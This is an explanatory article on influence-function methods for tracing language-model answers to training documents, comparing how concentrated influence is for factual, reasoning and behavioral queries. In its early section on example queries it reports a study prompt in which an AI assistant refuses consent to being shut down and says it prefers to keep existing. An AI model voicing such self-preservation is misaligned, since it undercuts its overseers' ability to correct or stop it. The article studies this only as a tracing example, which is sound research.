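# How concentrated training-data influence is for factual, reasoning and behavioral answers of language models

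## How training-data influence is scored, and four senses in which it can be concentrated

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, usually billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token well across a very large corpus of web pages, books, code and other text. In post-training, they use much less data, such as written demonstrations and human ratings of answers, to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Training leaves no record of which documents made a particular answer likely, because every document adjusts the same parameters.

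*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines training data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or changed its weight. One reason to do this, according to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), is to find out whether outputs rely on memorization or on more sophisticated processing.

A common summary of the results is that factual answers depend on a few documents that state the fact, while reasoning answers draw a little on each of many documents that show a procedure. This is a claim about how concentrated influence is, but "concentrated" can mean at least four things. Influence can be more concentrated for one answer than for another by one measure, and less concentrated by a different measure.

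### Three queries and one counterfactual

These studies trace a query, meaning a prompt together with the model's completion. For one factual query in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the tallest mountain in the world and its height, and it answered Mount Everest, at 29,029 feet. One of their reasoning prompts is to find the value of (7 - 4) * 7, with an instruction to think step by step, and the completion works out 7 - 4 = 3 and then 3 * 7 = 21.

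A behavioral query is one whose completion expresses a persona, a preference or a goal. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which uses models of up to 52 billion parameters, includes an example in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant answers that it does not consent and would prefer to continue existing and learning.

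For all three, the question is how much the log-probability of the exact completion would rise or fall if one document in the pretraining corpus were given slightly more weight, as if the corpus had held another copy. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the completion, given the prompt. Measuring the change directly would mean retraining the model on the changed corpus once for every document of interest, which would take too much compute. An influence function estimates the change from the trained model alone. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017.

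Both studies score only pretraining documents, so a fine-tuning example cannot appear in either ranking, however much it influenced the answer. Grosse and colleagues took many of their completions from a post-trained assistant but computed influence on smaller, pretrained models. They treat the scores as evidence of why a response was already in the pretrained model's repertoire, not of why the post-trained assistant gave that response rather than another. Ruis and colleagues took the completions and query gradients from an instruction-tuned model and the document gradients from its base model.

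### From gradients to a score

The formula that Grosse and colleagues use is

Influence(d) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

where θ stands for the trained parameters and d for the document. It is easiest to read from right to left.

The last term, ∇L(d, θ), is the document gradient. L is the model's loss on the document, which is the sum of the negative log-probabilities it assigns to each successive token. The gradient gives the rate at which that loss rises as each parameter increases. Because training lowers loss, giving the document extra weight pushes the parameters against the gradient, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

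The middle term converts this push into a change in the parameters. It approximates the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained parameters. In a direction where the loss curves sharply, even a small move would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, so another copy of one document hardly shifts the parameters. The same push moves them much further in a flat direction. Multiplying by the inverse accounts for this by shrinking the push where the curvature is high and enlarging it where the curvature is low.

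The first term, ∇f(θ), is the query gradient, where f is the log-probability of the completion. It gives how sensitive f is to each parameter. Multiplying each parameter's sensitivity by its estimated movement and summing over all parameters gives the estimated change in log-probability.

A made-up example with two parameters shows what the Hessian does. Suppose the query gradient is (2, 1), the document gradient is (−1, −1), and the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Without curvature, the score is 2 + 1 = 3, and two thirds of it comes from the first parameter. With curvature, the score is 2/10 + 1/0.5 = 2.2, and only 0.2 comes from the first parameter. A method that ignores curvature can therefore rank documents by their effect on parameters that the rest of the corpus holds nearly fixed.

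For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has 7 billion rows and columns, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. It may also have negative curvature or no inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Grosse and colleagues replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the G in the formula, which never has negative curvature. They then add λI, a small constant λ times the identity matrix I, so that an inverse always exists.

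They then approximate G with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the network's layers as independent, which breaks the matrix into one block per layer. Within each block, it assumes that the signals entering the layer vary independently of the gradients at the layer's output, so the block factors into two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with 1,000 rows each replace one with a million rows. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the curvature strengths these factors imply can be inaccurate. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions the factors give and re-estimates the strength along each one from data.

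Even so, Ruis and colleagues had to estimate around 70 billion numbers to describe the curvature for Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model, and around 320 billion for its 35-billion-parameter model. Both teams also restrict the calculation to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treat the attention layers as fixed. The scores therefore exclude any influence a document has through attention weights. This omission could matter more for reasoning than for facts, since some earlier research places certain reasoning operations in the attention heads. Ruis and colleagues suggest investigating this connection.

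### Signs, nats and samples

A positive score means that more weight on the document would make the completion more likely, and a negative score means that more weight would make it less likely. A score of 1 means that log-probability rises by 1, which multiplies the probability of the whole completion by e, or about 2.7. A score of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.1. The estimate is linear, so the predicted effect of removing a copy is the same size as that of adding one, with the opposite sign.

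Raw scores are hard to compare across queries because a long, surprising completion has more log-probability to gain than a short, obvious one. Ruis and colleagues therefore divide each score by the completion's information content in nats, which is −ln(p) if the model gives the completion probability p. If a document scores 0.2 on a 10-nat completion and another scores 0.2 on a 40-nat completion, the normalized scores are 0.02 and 0.005. This division doesn't change the ranking of documents within a query, but it can change which of two queries looks more dependent on its documents. Information content also differs from length, so a chain of steps that the model writes with near certainty may run to many lines but contain few nats.

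Scoring a whole corpus requires a gradient for every document, which takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues used two methods to reduce this. One was to filter the corpus by word overlap with the query and score only the best 10,000 matches, but this misses documents that resemble the query in meaning but not in wording. The other was to scan an unfiltered sample, which had at least 10 million sequences in most of their experiments. They held compressed gradients for many queries in memory, so each document needed only one pass. Ruis and colleagues also scanned an unfiltered sample. They drew six documents from every pretraining batch, giving 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or 2.5 billion tokens.

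A small sample of the corpus is most likely to miss information that few documents contain. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample holds 1% of the corpus and that only twenty documents in the corpus state some fact. The chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If 20,000 documents show a procedure, the sample will almost always include about 200 of them. So when even the highest-ranked document has a low score, the answer may depend little on any document, or the documents it depends on may not be in the sample.

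### TrackStar, which scores everything

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of English web text. They then scored all 365 million C4 passages, about 160 billion tokens, against thousands of factual queries, instead of scoring only a sample. Their method, TrackStar, still compares a query gradient with a document gradient, but processes both differently before comparing them.

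TrackStar starts from the gradient with respect to nearly all parameters, including attention. It divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, which the optimizer already produced during training, so that a few outlier parameters do not dominate. A random projection then compresses the billions of entries to 65,536. TrackStar corrects this smaller vector for curvature, and the correction also reduces the weight of components that all queries of a task share, because otherwise the top documents tend to resemble the question's template. It then scales every vector to length one. The score is the dot product of the query's vector and the document's vector, which is now their cosine, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely their directions agree.

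The compressed document gradients take up 87 terabytes, but the team computes them only once and can reuse them for new queries. In the sampled EK-FAC studies, a new query requires another pass over the documents.

Scaling to length one keeps long, irrelevant passages with large gradients from crowding the top of the list. But the scaled score no longer measures the size of an effect. A cosine of 0.3, for example, cannot be converted into a rise in log-probability. TrackStar can therefore identify which passages matter most for an answer and what they contain, but measuring how much each one matters requires an unscaled method or a separate test.

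### How far the scores have held up

For neural networks, influence functions track the proximal Bregman response function and match the results of removing a document and retraining poorly. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* describes this function as the effect of removing one data point while the outputs on all other training data change as little as possible. The procedure behind it makes a small adjustment to the finished model for the one document and penalizes changes in the model's other outputs or in its parameters. Retraining without the document is therefore the wrong check on an influence score for a neural network, and it is rarely feasible for a large model.

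Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this target. On small networks, and on a language model with 810 million parameters and five queries (including the shutdown query), they correlated the scores of 500 training examples with the directly computed response. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, an older and much slower iterative method, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the local response. They say they do not address whether that response captures what happened during pretraining, and they expect the scores to miss large reorganizations inside a network as it learns.

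Ruis and colleagues came closer to an intervention. They fine-tuned a model on a small dataset, removed the examples with the highest influence on a set of 50 validation questions, and fine-tuned the original model again five times. They then compared the resulting accuracy with that from removing the same number of examples at random. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test that involves some arithmetic, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples. Accuracy was 0.57 after removing 2,000 examples at random, 0.38 after removing the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest, and 0.43 after removing the 2,000 that a simpler gradient method ranked highest. On RACE, a multiple-choice test, they removed 2,500 of 10,000 examples, and accuracy was 0.81 with random removal, 0.74 with EK-FAC and 0.79 with the simpler method. This supports the claim that highly ranked documents affect whether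 answers are right, and not only how probable a given string is. However, the test removed thousands of fine-tuning examples at once, while the main results concern single pretraining documents.

To test TrackStar, Chang and colleagues trained the final model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The gain averaged 2.11% over the top ten passages for each query. Removing the curvature correction lowered it to 1.95%, and also removing the scaling to length one lowered it to 0.04%. Training on the passages again therefore does affect the final model, but their effect may have been different when the model was first trained on them, because a fact that a model has already learned well produces little gradient.

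Two later findings are reasons for some caution. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) ran EK-FAC on Pythia-2.8B, an open model, with 400 candidate documents. It judged the top documents poor, as it did those from its own method, and repeating the computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The paper acknowledges that so few candidates may have included no good ones. Checking scores by retraining also still takes a lot of computation, even at modest scale. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU-hours. I would not expect individual scores in a large study to be exact. Comparisons between groups of queries, over many documents, are more reliable as long as the errors affect both groups similarly.

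### Strength per document and top share

Strength per document is the absolute amount of influence that single documents have per nat of the completion. Top share is a relative measure, the fraction of a query's total positive influence that comes from its highest-ranked documents. People who say that an answer "rests on a few documents" could mean either.

Two invented queries, with scores already divided by nats, show how top share and strength per document can differ. Query A has 10 documents that score 0.1 each and 1,000 that score 0.001 each. Query B has the same numbers of documents, but every score is a tenth as large. The top ten documents contribute 1 out of a total of 2 in A and 0.1 out of 0.2 in B. They hold half the influence in both cases, so the queries are equally concentrated by top share. By strength per document, A is far more concentrated because each of its scores is ten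 times as large as the corresponding score in B.

Real data show the same gap between top share and strength per document. For the queries that Grosse and colleagues examined on a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence. But on their 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence that scored above 1, although the completions carried much more than 1 nat. They concluded that many sequences had contributed to each completion. The two measures also differ in the larger model that Ruis and colleagues studied, where reasoning answers usually have lower strength per document but a slightly higher top share than factual answers.

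Top share is the less reliable of the two measures. Its denominator is the sum of the positive scores only, which overstates the total influence if much of the ranking consists of small positive and negative scores that cancel out. Grosse and colleagues call the measure very crude for this reason and suspect that it understates concentration.

### From a rank slope to a top share

Ruis and colleagues summarize the shape of a ranking with its rank slope. They sort the documents from most to least influential and plot influence against rank, with both axes logarithmic. The top of the ranking lies close to a straight line, and the rank slope is the slope of that line. A straight line on these axes represents a power law, in which the document at rank r has influence C · r⁻ᵃ, where −a is the slope and C is the influence at rank 1.

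To get a top share, add up the influence of the first k documents and divide by the sum for the first n. When a is below 1 and k is not too small, the sum of the first k terms is roughly C · k¹⁻ᵃ / (1 − a). The same expression holds for n, and in the division both C and 1 − a cancel:

share of the top k among the first n ≈ (k/n)¹⁻ᵃ

If the line is flat (a = 0), the top 50 of 500 documents have exactly 10% of the influence. Their share rises to about 20% at a slope of −0.3 and about 25% at −0.4. The average slopes that Ruis and colleagues report for their groups of queries all lie between −0.3 and −0.4, so the top 50's share differs between groups by a few percentage points.

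C drops out of the slope, which expresses the contrast between queries A and B algebraically. If every document were ten times weaker, the whole curve would move down the plot but keep the same slope. The rank slope therefore doesn't measure strength per document. It also doesn't determine the top share of the entire sample, because the line describes only the top 500 of 5 million documents and may not continue beyond them.

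The two main studies both fit power laws, but their exponents have opposite meanings. Grosse and colleagues fit the distribution of scores (how quickly the number of documents falls as the score rises), so a larger exponent means that very high scores are rarer, which goes with a flatter ranking and a smaller top share. The other study fits score against rank, where a steeper line goes with a larger top share.

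### Specificity and volatility

The other two senses need more than one query. Specificity is how little the influential documents of one query overlap with those of other queries of the same kind. If the documents that influence the Everest answer don't influence the answer about when a certain library opened, the influence on each is specific. Influence is general when, for example, one page on how to compute a slope raises the probability of twenty different slope answers. A query can have both a high top share and low specificity, for example, if the same ten documents hold half the influence on every query of its kind.

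Ruis and colleagues measure this by correlating the scores of all 5 million documents for two queries. A correlation near 1 means that the documents affect both completions in the same way, and one near 0 means that a document's effect on one completion doesn't help predict its effect on the other. This is a broader test than overlap among the top documents. For one pair of control queries, the correlation was 0.35 overall, about 0.2 among positive scores and 0.44 among negative scores, so the agreement came mostly from documents that made the completions less likely.

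Volatility is how much the influence at a given rank varies between queries of the same kind. If the tenth-ranked document scores 0.05 per nat for one factual query and 0.0005 for another, while the tenth-ranked documents for two arithmetic queries score 0.004 and 0.006, the factual queries are more volatile, whatever their averages. Ruis and colleagues take high volatility as a sign that answers depend on specific, infrequent documents, because a random sample will contain such documents for some queries and miss them for others. That is plausible, but a set of questions ranging from famous facts to obscure ones would also produce volatility, even if the sample missed none of these documents.

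### Documents and corpus regions

All four measures count documents, but influence can also be measured by corpus region, a class of documents that share a topic, genre or format, such as programming forums, encyclopedia articles or science fiction. Suppose 50,000 forum posts each add 0.00001 to some completion and the rest of the corpus adds nothing. The influence is then about as diffuse as it can be across documents but completely concentrated in one region, and a developer who filtered out the forum might lose the answer. Ruis and colleagues partly address this by counting which source datasets the top documents come from. For reasoning queries, they find that a few sources, including code, appear far more often than chance would predict.

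Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that adding up the scores of a region's documents does not, in general, give the region's influence. Each score estimates the effect of a small change to one document while the others stay in place. If two documents state the same fact, removing either may change little because the other remains, but removing both may change a lot, which the sum of their two small scores does not reflect. Broad regions can also contain documents with opposing effects, so a total near zero can hide large effects in both directions.

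Matlin and colleagues add that removing data, reweighting it and replacing it are separate counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one does not support a conclusion about another. Influence scores estimate the effect of reweighting single documents. A claim that an answer or tendency comes from a genre of text is about removing or replacing the whole genre, and the direct way to test it is to train a model without that genre.

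## Factual answers and the documents that state the fact

Depending on the study and the model, researchers find the fact in the top-ranked documents for 30% to 55% of questions, but many other documents near the top never state it. The common summary is therefore partly right that the documents behind a factual answer contain the fact. Its other claim, that only a few documents are behind each answer, has much weaker support.

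### Searching the top documents for the answer

Ruis and colleagues asked each of their two models 40 factual questions, 16 of which were the same for both. They chose the questions so that each model answered half correctly. They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 highest-ranked documents, the top 0.01% of the 5 million they sampled.

For each question, the team first listed keywords that a document with the answer should contain. The keywords for the Everest question included "Mount Everest", "29029" and "8848" (the height in metres). They searched the top 100 documents for these words and read through the matches. They then prompted Command R+, a Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, to look for the answer in all 500 documents, and checked its findings by hand. Command R+ found every answer that the keyword search had found, and some more.

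The answer appeared in the top-ranked documents for 55% of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and for 30% with the 35-billion-parameter model. It almost never appeared for reasoning questions. Some of the documents gave the fact in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese. This suggests that the ranking reflects more than shared wording, although names and numbers can match across languages. Wikipedia and trivia were among the most influential sources.

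The team gave the larger model more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and they think this explains its lower rate. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that larger models depend less on documents that state the fact.

The rates also reveal little about the questions for which the search found nothing. Even if every document stating a fact reached the top 500 whenever the sample contained it, the search would still fail when the sample contained no such document. If a random sample contains m of these documents on average, the chance that it contains none is about e⁻ᵐ. An m of about 0.8 would then give a success rate of 55%, and an m of about 0.36 would give 30%. If the sample were 1% of the corpus, these values would correspond to facts stated in 80 and 36 documents. Real facts differ widely in how common they are, so these numbers are only illustrative, but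 they show that sampling alone could account for all the missing answers. The questions that the models got wrong may also lower the rates, because the scores for those questions measure influence on the wrong answer, and there is no obvious reason why a page with the right answer would make a wrong one more likely.

Before searching, the team divided each document's score by the size of the document's gradient and ranked the documents again, because earlier work had found that this reduces noise. The 55% and 30% rates come from this adjusted ranking, whereas strength per document comes from the ranking by estimated change in log-probability.

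### Inflation, George Washington and invented facts

Grosse and colleagues looked at individual factual queries a year earlier. One pairs the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". The most influential sequence they show for their 810-million-parameter model is a textbook passage that calls this index the most common measure of inflation. For the 52-billion-parameter model, it is a series of jumbled exam questions about gross domestic product that also states the fact. They report that for simple factual queries like this one, the 100 most influential sequences often contain the needed information at every model size. For more abstract queries, the smaller model's top sequences often shared only words with the query.

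Both scores are modest. The textbook passage scores 0.122, so another copy of it would raise the probability of the completion by about 13% in the smaller model. The exam questions score 0.055, which corresponds to an increase of about 6% in the larger model. Neither model's answer seems to depend on its top document alone.

The ranking of documents also depends on which of the network's layers are counted. When the team counted only the upper or only the lower third of the larger model's layers, the top sequence mentioned the Consumer Price Index. When they counted only the middle third, the top sequence was an article about economic indicators such as consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income, and it didn't mention the index. For simple factual completions, most of the influence is in the upper layers, which is one reason the overall ranking favors text with the exact phrase.

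For a second query, "The first President of the United States was", with the completion "George Washington", the top sequences consistently contained both the name and, before it, a phrase like "first President of the United States". To test whether the order mattered, the team invented two facts that the model could not already know: that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and that a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium. They then wrote many short texts about each fact and calculated the influence each text would have. This is possible for any text, whether or not it was in the training data, because the formula needs only the text's gradient.

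Rewording the fact made little difference to the influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Removing the name brought the influence close to zero, and changing the meaning reduced it. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also reduced it a lot, even though the fact is the same. The remaining influence did not change when the team deleted everything about the presidency from the reversed sentence, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone, and the reversed sentence had taught the model nothing about who was president.

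Grosse and colleagues suggest that word order matters because a model processes the words it is given from the lower layers upward, but works out the details of its predictions in the upper layers. A text that ends with the name trains the upper layers to produce that name after the description, while a text that begins with the name trains the lower layers to recognize it and the upper layers to produce the description. Since the layers don't share parameters, learning a fact in one order doesn't directly teach the other. The team adds that full training might still carry facts across word orders in ways that the scores don't capture.

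If the scores are right, a document that states a fact is influential only when the terms of the question come before the answer in its text. A search that counts every document stating the fact, in either order, will therefore include some that contribute little to the answer.

### Famous quotations

Memorized quotations should be the completions that depend most directly on documents containing them. Grosse and colleagues used six famous passages to check that their method could detect memorization. For every passage and all four model sizes, the top 100 influential sequences contained text nearly identical to the passage.

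The scores vary greatly, however. In one example, the prompt is the opening of the Gettysburg Address and the completion continues it for three sentences. The top sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model is a text that includes the whole speech. It scores 0.452, so another copy would multiply the probability of the completion by about 1.6. In another example, the prompt is the first half of the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* and the completion is the nine-word second half. The top sequence is a book review that quotes the sentence exactly, but it scores only 0.009, so another copy would raise the probability by less than 1%.

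An exact match therefore doesn't guarantee a high score. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but part of it may come from the Gettysburg completion being longer. The probability the model already assigns to the text should matter too. If a completion already has a probability of 0.98, no document could actually raise its log-probability by more than about 0.02, since that would make the probability 1. A sentence that appears very often in the training data can thus have low scores on every copy.

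The quotations are also evidence against the idea that influence comes from only a few sequences. They are the clearest case of copying, yet the scan found at least 100 sequences with almost the same text as each quotation. For ordinary answers from an AI assistant, the team found no case in which one sequence dominated the influence.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

Chang and colleagues directly tested whether the passages that state a fact are also the ones that influence the answer. TrackStar scores the whole training corpus, so their results cannot be explained by documents missing from the search.

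They trained three models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on two passes through C4. Their facts come from T-REx, a dataset that links pairs of entities by a relation, such as (Carleton College, country, USA). They wrote a prompt for each of 97 relations, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly for 32.4% of the full set of 1.2 million facts.

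They traced 5,415 facts, balanced by how many C4 passages mention both entities, from fewer than ten to hundreds of thousands. For every fact they traced the correct answer, even when the model got it wrong. They then compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model being traced. BM25 is a standard text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Gecko is an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors and matches them by meaning.

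They tested each method on C4 and on a separate set of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. They first checked whether any of the method's top ten passages stated the fact. In the Wikipedia set, T-REx already marks the sentences that state each fact. For C4, a second language model made this judgment, and a hand check found that it was wrong in 13% of the cases it marked as stating the fact and 11% of those it marked as not stating it. They also measured how much, on average, one more training step on one of the top ten passages raised the probability of the correct answer.

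| Ranking method | Wikipedia: fact found in top ten | Wikipedia: gain from one step | C4: fact found in top ten | C4: gain from one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41% | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31% | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but on C4 the passages TrackStar finds have over 2.5 times as much effect on the model's answer. Even the Wikipedia sentences that T-REx marks as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the passages TrackStar retrieved.

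For 51.5% of the facts, a passage that states the fact is among the ten most influential out of 365 million, which is still substantial evidence for the first half of the common claim. But this rate depends heavily on how the method scales its scores. It fell to 39.3% without the curvature correction, and to 1.5% when the scaling to length one was also removed. Ruis and colleagues might therefore have found far fewer answers if they had searched their ranking without adjusting for gradient size.

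The one-step test also favors TrackStar to some extent, because both the test and TrackStar use the finished model, on which a passage that taught the fact early in training may have little further effect. Chang and colleagues' breakdown of the Wikipedia results fits this explanation. For facts the model already got right, the marked sentences raised the probability by 0.32% and TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.69%, more than twice as much. For facts it got wrong, the increases were 1.10% and 1.42%, so TrackStar's advantage was much smaller. Some of the gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer may therefore come from measuring influence after the model has learned the fact.

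The gap also narrows as models improve. Passages that state the fact moved up in TrackStar's rankings as the models gained parameters and as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. The drop from 55% to 30% in the other study goes the other way, but the larger model in that study was tested on harder questions, so the two results don't conflict.

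More recently, *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with EK-FAC influence on six small models, including OLMo2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from a family with open training data. The study used both methods to rank 100,000 documents for 100 varied prompts, such as one about a cat's favorite activity. For OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with about 0.1% expected from unrelated rankings. Agreement was only 1% when the influence method left out curvature, so better influence estimates agreed more with text search. Agreement also varied between prompts, from almost complete to none.

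These prompts don't test facts specifically, and the rankings don't account for whether a document made the answer more or less likely. But the result agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that text search and influence overlap but are far from interchangeable. So OLMoTrace, which traces the outputs of OLMo models to their training data by matching text, may well return a document that states the same thing as the answer but isn't among the documents that did most to produce it.

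### What the other influential passages contain

Many of TrackStar's top passages are clearly related to the fact without stating it. Chang and colleagues sorted the top ten passages for each fact into those that stated it, mentioned both entities without stating it, mentioned only one entity, or mentioned neither. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer.

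Some of these passages seem to reinforce a type of relation. For the prompt that asks what Disneyland is named after, the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It shows that a place can be named after a person and that the place's name is a clue to who that person is, though it has nothing to do with Walt Disney. Other passages make a common answer more likely in general. A model trained on many mentions of "New York" may be more likely to give that answer whenever a prompt asks for a city.

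Names can also provide clues to an answer. Given a prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. The top passage is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who wrote about Ethiopian politics, and the second is a comment on a song by another Alemayehu. The model may have inferred the Ethiopian capital from an Ethiopian name without having learned about Shumye's death. If so, tracing the answer leads to documents about the name because the answer didn't depend on a document about the fact.

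In other cases, the passage states a related fact from which the answer can be inferred. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Some top passages are unrelated to the question. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage is an advertisement for a podcast about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*.

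Wrong answers give further evidence of guessing. Chang and colleagues also traced the model's incorrect answers to 1,592 of the questions. For 28.5% of these, at least one top passage stated the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model called him an actor. But only 7.1% of all the top passages stated the model's answer, and far more matched part of a name.

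A correct factual answer can come from a document that states the fact, from general expectations about names and relations, or from both. Experiments that use only well-known facts would probably miss much of the guessing, because partial matches are more common among the top passages for rare facts.

### How many documents a fact needs

The evidence that each factual answer depends on only a few documents is less direct. Ruis and colleagues found 30 separate documents with answers for the 7-billion-parameter model and 15 for the larger one. If their percentages refer to all 40 questions, these documents cover 22 and 12 questions respectively, so most questions with an answer in the top 500 had only one document that contained it. This could mean that each answer depends on very few documents, but a small sample of a large corpus would give the same result if each fact appeared in many documents.

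In Chang and colleagues' one-step test, the effect seems to decline gradually from one passage to the next, with no small group of passages having a far larger effect than the rest. On the Wikipedia sentences, the top passage raised the probability of the correct answer by 1.90% on average. The averages for the top three, five and ten imply gains of about 1.15% per passage at ranks two and three, 0.85% at ranks four and five, and 0.62% at ranks six to ten. The passages ranked six to ten are therefore not negligible, and the top passage supplies only about a fifth of the sum for the top ten. That sum is not the effect of training on all ten, because each gain comes from a separate step on the same finished model.

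Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need a broader set of documents for facts than for reasoning, because it has to see the same information many times before memorizing it. They proposed this after finding that influence was slightly less concentrated at the top of the ranking for factual questions, and they note in support that some answers appeared several times in the top 500. The idea also fits the small gains from one training step on a sentence stating the fact, which raised the probability of the correct answer by only about 1% even for facts the model got wrong. However, this is weak evidence about how many repetitions a model needs, because a step at the end of training may teach it more or less than the same step would have earlier.

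Passages that state the fact make up a smaller share of the top ten for rare facts, where few such passages exist. The share also falls for the most common facts, whose entities appear together in at least 10,000 passages. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to badly formed items in the dataset, such as a question about which country "City" is in. They also suspect that the model learns very common facts early, after which the passages that state them produce almost no gradient.

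Researchers can't tell from a finished model's influence scores how many documents it needed to learn a fact, because thousands of redundant documents can each score low even if removing them all would make the model lose the fact. To measure this, they would have to control the number of repetitions directly, for instance by adding invented facts to a training corpus at different frequencies and testing which ones the model can recall.

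## Reasoning answers and the documents that show a procedure

A procedural document states or applies a method, such as the formula for the slope of a line. According to the common summary, reasoning answers depend on such documents, and one document helps with many problems of the same type, even when their numbers don't appear in it.

The main alternative is that models retrieve each step. A model could answer (7 - 4) * 7 because it had memorized 7 - 4 = 3 from one document and 3 * 7 = 21 from another. This is plausible for small numbers, since there are only about 10,000 ways to subtract one whole number up to 100 from another. In a blog post about their study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues say the first author had expected to find this.

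If models retrieve steps, the top documents for a problem should contain its particular calculations and differ from those for other problems of the same type. If models learn procedures, the top documents should contain the method, and many of them should recur across problems. The results support learning procedures most clearly for slopes, less clearly for arithmetic and only weakly for linear equations.

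### The problems and their worked answers

Ruis and colleagues traced 40 reasoning queries for each model, 20 for each of two types of problem. The 7-billion-parameter model solved two-step arithmetic problems and found the slopes of lines through two points. The 35-billion-parameter model solved the same slope problems and linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The problems had to be easy because the team wanted types on which a model got at least 80 of 100 test questions right. The arithmetic problems use numbers from 0 to 20, the equations always have a positive solution, and no answer is a fraction.

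The influence scores cover the whole worked answer, not only the final number. One query for the larger model asks for the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19). The completion first gives the formula, the change in y divided by the change in x. It then substitutes the coordinates to get (19 - 62) / (95 - 94), simplifies this to -43 / 1, and repeats the question with the answer, -43. Another query uses the points (90, 20) and (94, 64). Its completion has the same wording and steps and ends with 11.

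A document that made the model more likely to begin with the formula would raise the log-probability of both completions, even if it had no effect on the subtraction.

### Influence across problems of one type

For these two slope queries, the scores of the 5 million sampled documents had a correlation of 0.89. The highest correlation for any pair was 0.96, between two arithmetic problems that both subtract 4 and then multiply by 7. The average correlation was 0.32 among the smaller model's slope queries and 0.16 among the larger model's linear equations. Among factual queries, it was 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one.

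Influence is therefore much less specific for slope answers than for factual ones. But influence scores for slope queries mostly did not correlate with scores for linear equations, and the team found no evidence that the models had generalized from documents about one type of problem to another.

### Searching for the answers to the steps

The team searched the top 500 documents for the answers to reasoning queries, as they had for facts. They counted an answer as present even if its steps were in separate documents. They still found answers to only two of the smaller model's queries, or 7.4% of those it had answered correctly, and to none of the larger model's. According to the blog post by Ruis and colleagues, the rates of 55% and 30% for facts also cover only correctly answered questions, so they correspond to 11 and 6 questions out of 20.

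One of the two answers was to the question (5 - 3) * 12. The document ranked second for this query is a practice sheet on the order of operations, in which 5 - 3 becomes 2 inside a longer expression. The document ranked 68th contains 2 * 12 = 24. But the practice sheet is also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, so it probably ranks high because it demonstrates the method, not because it contains 5 - 3. By contrast, a pest-control page that gives "maggots" as the name for housefly larvae is in the top ten only for the question about those larvae.

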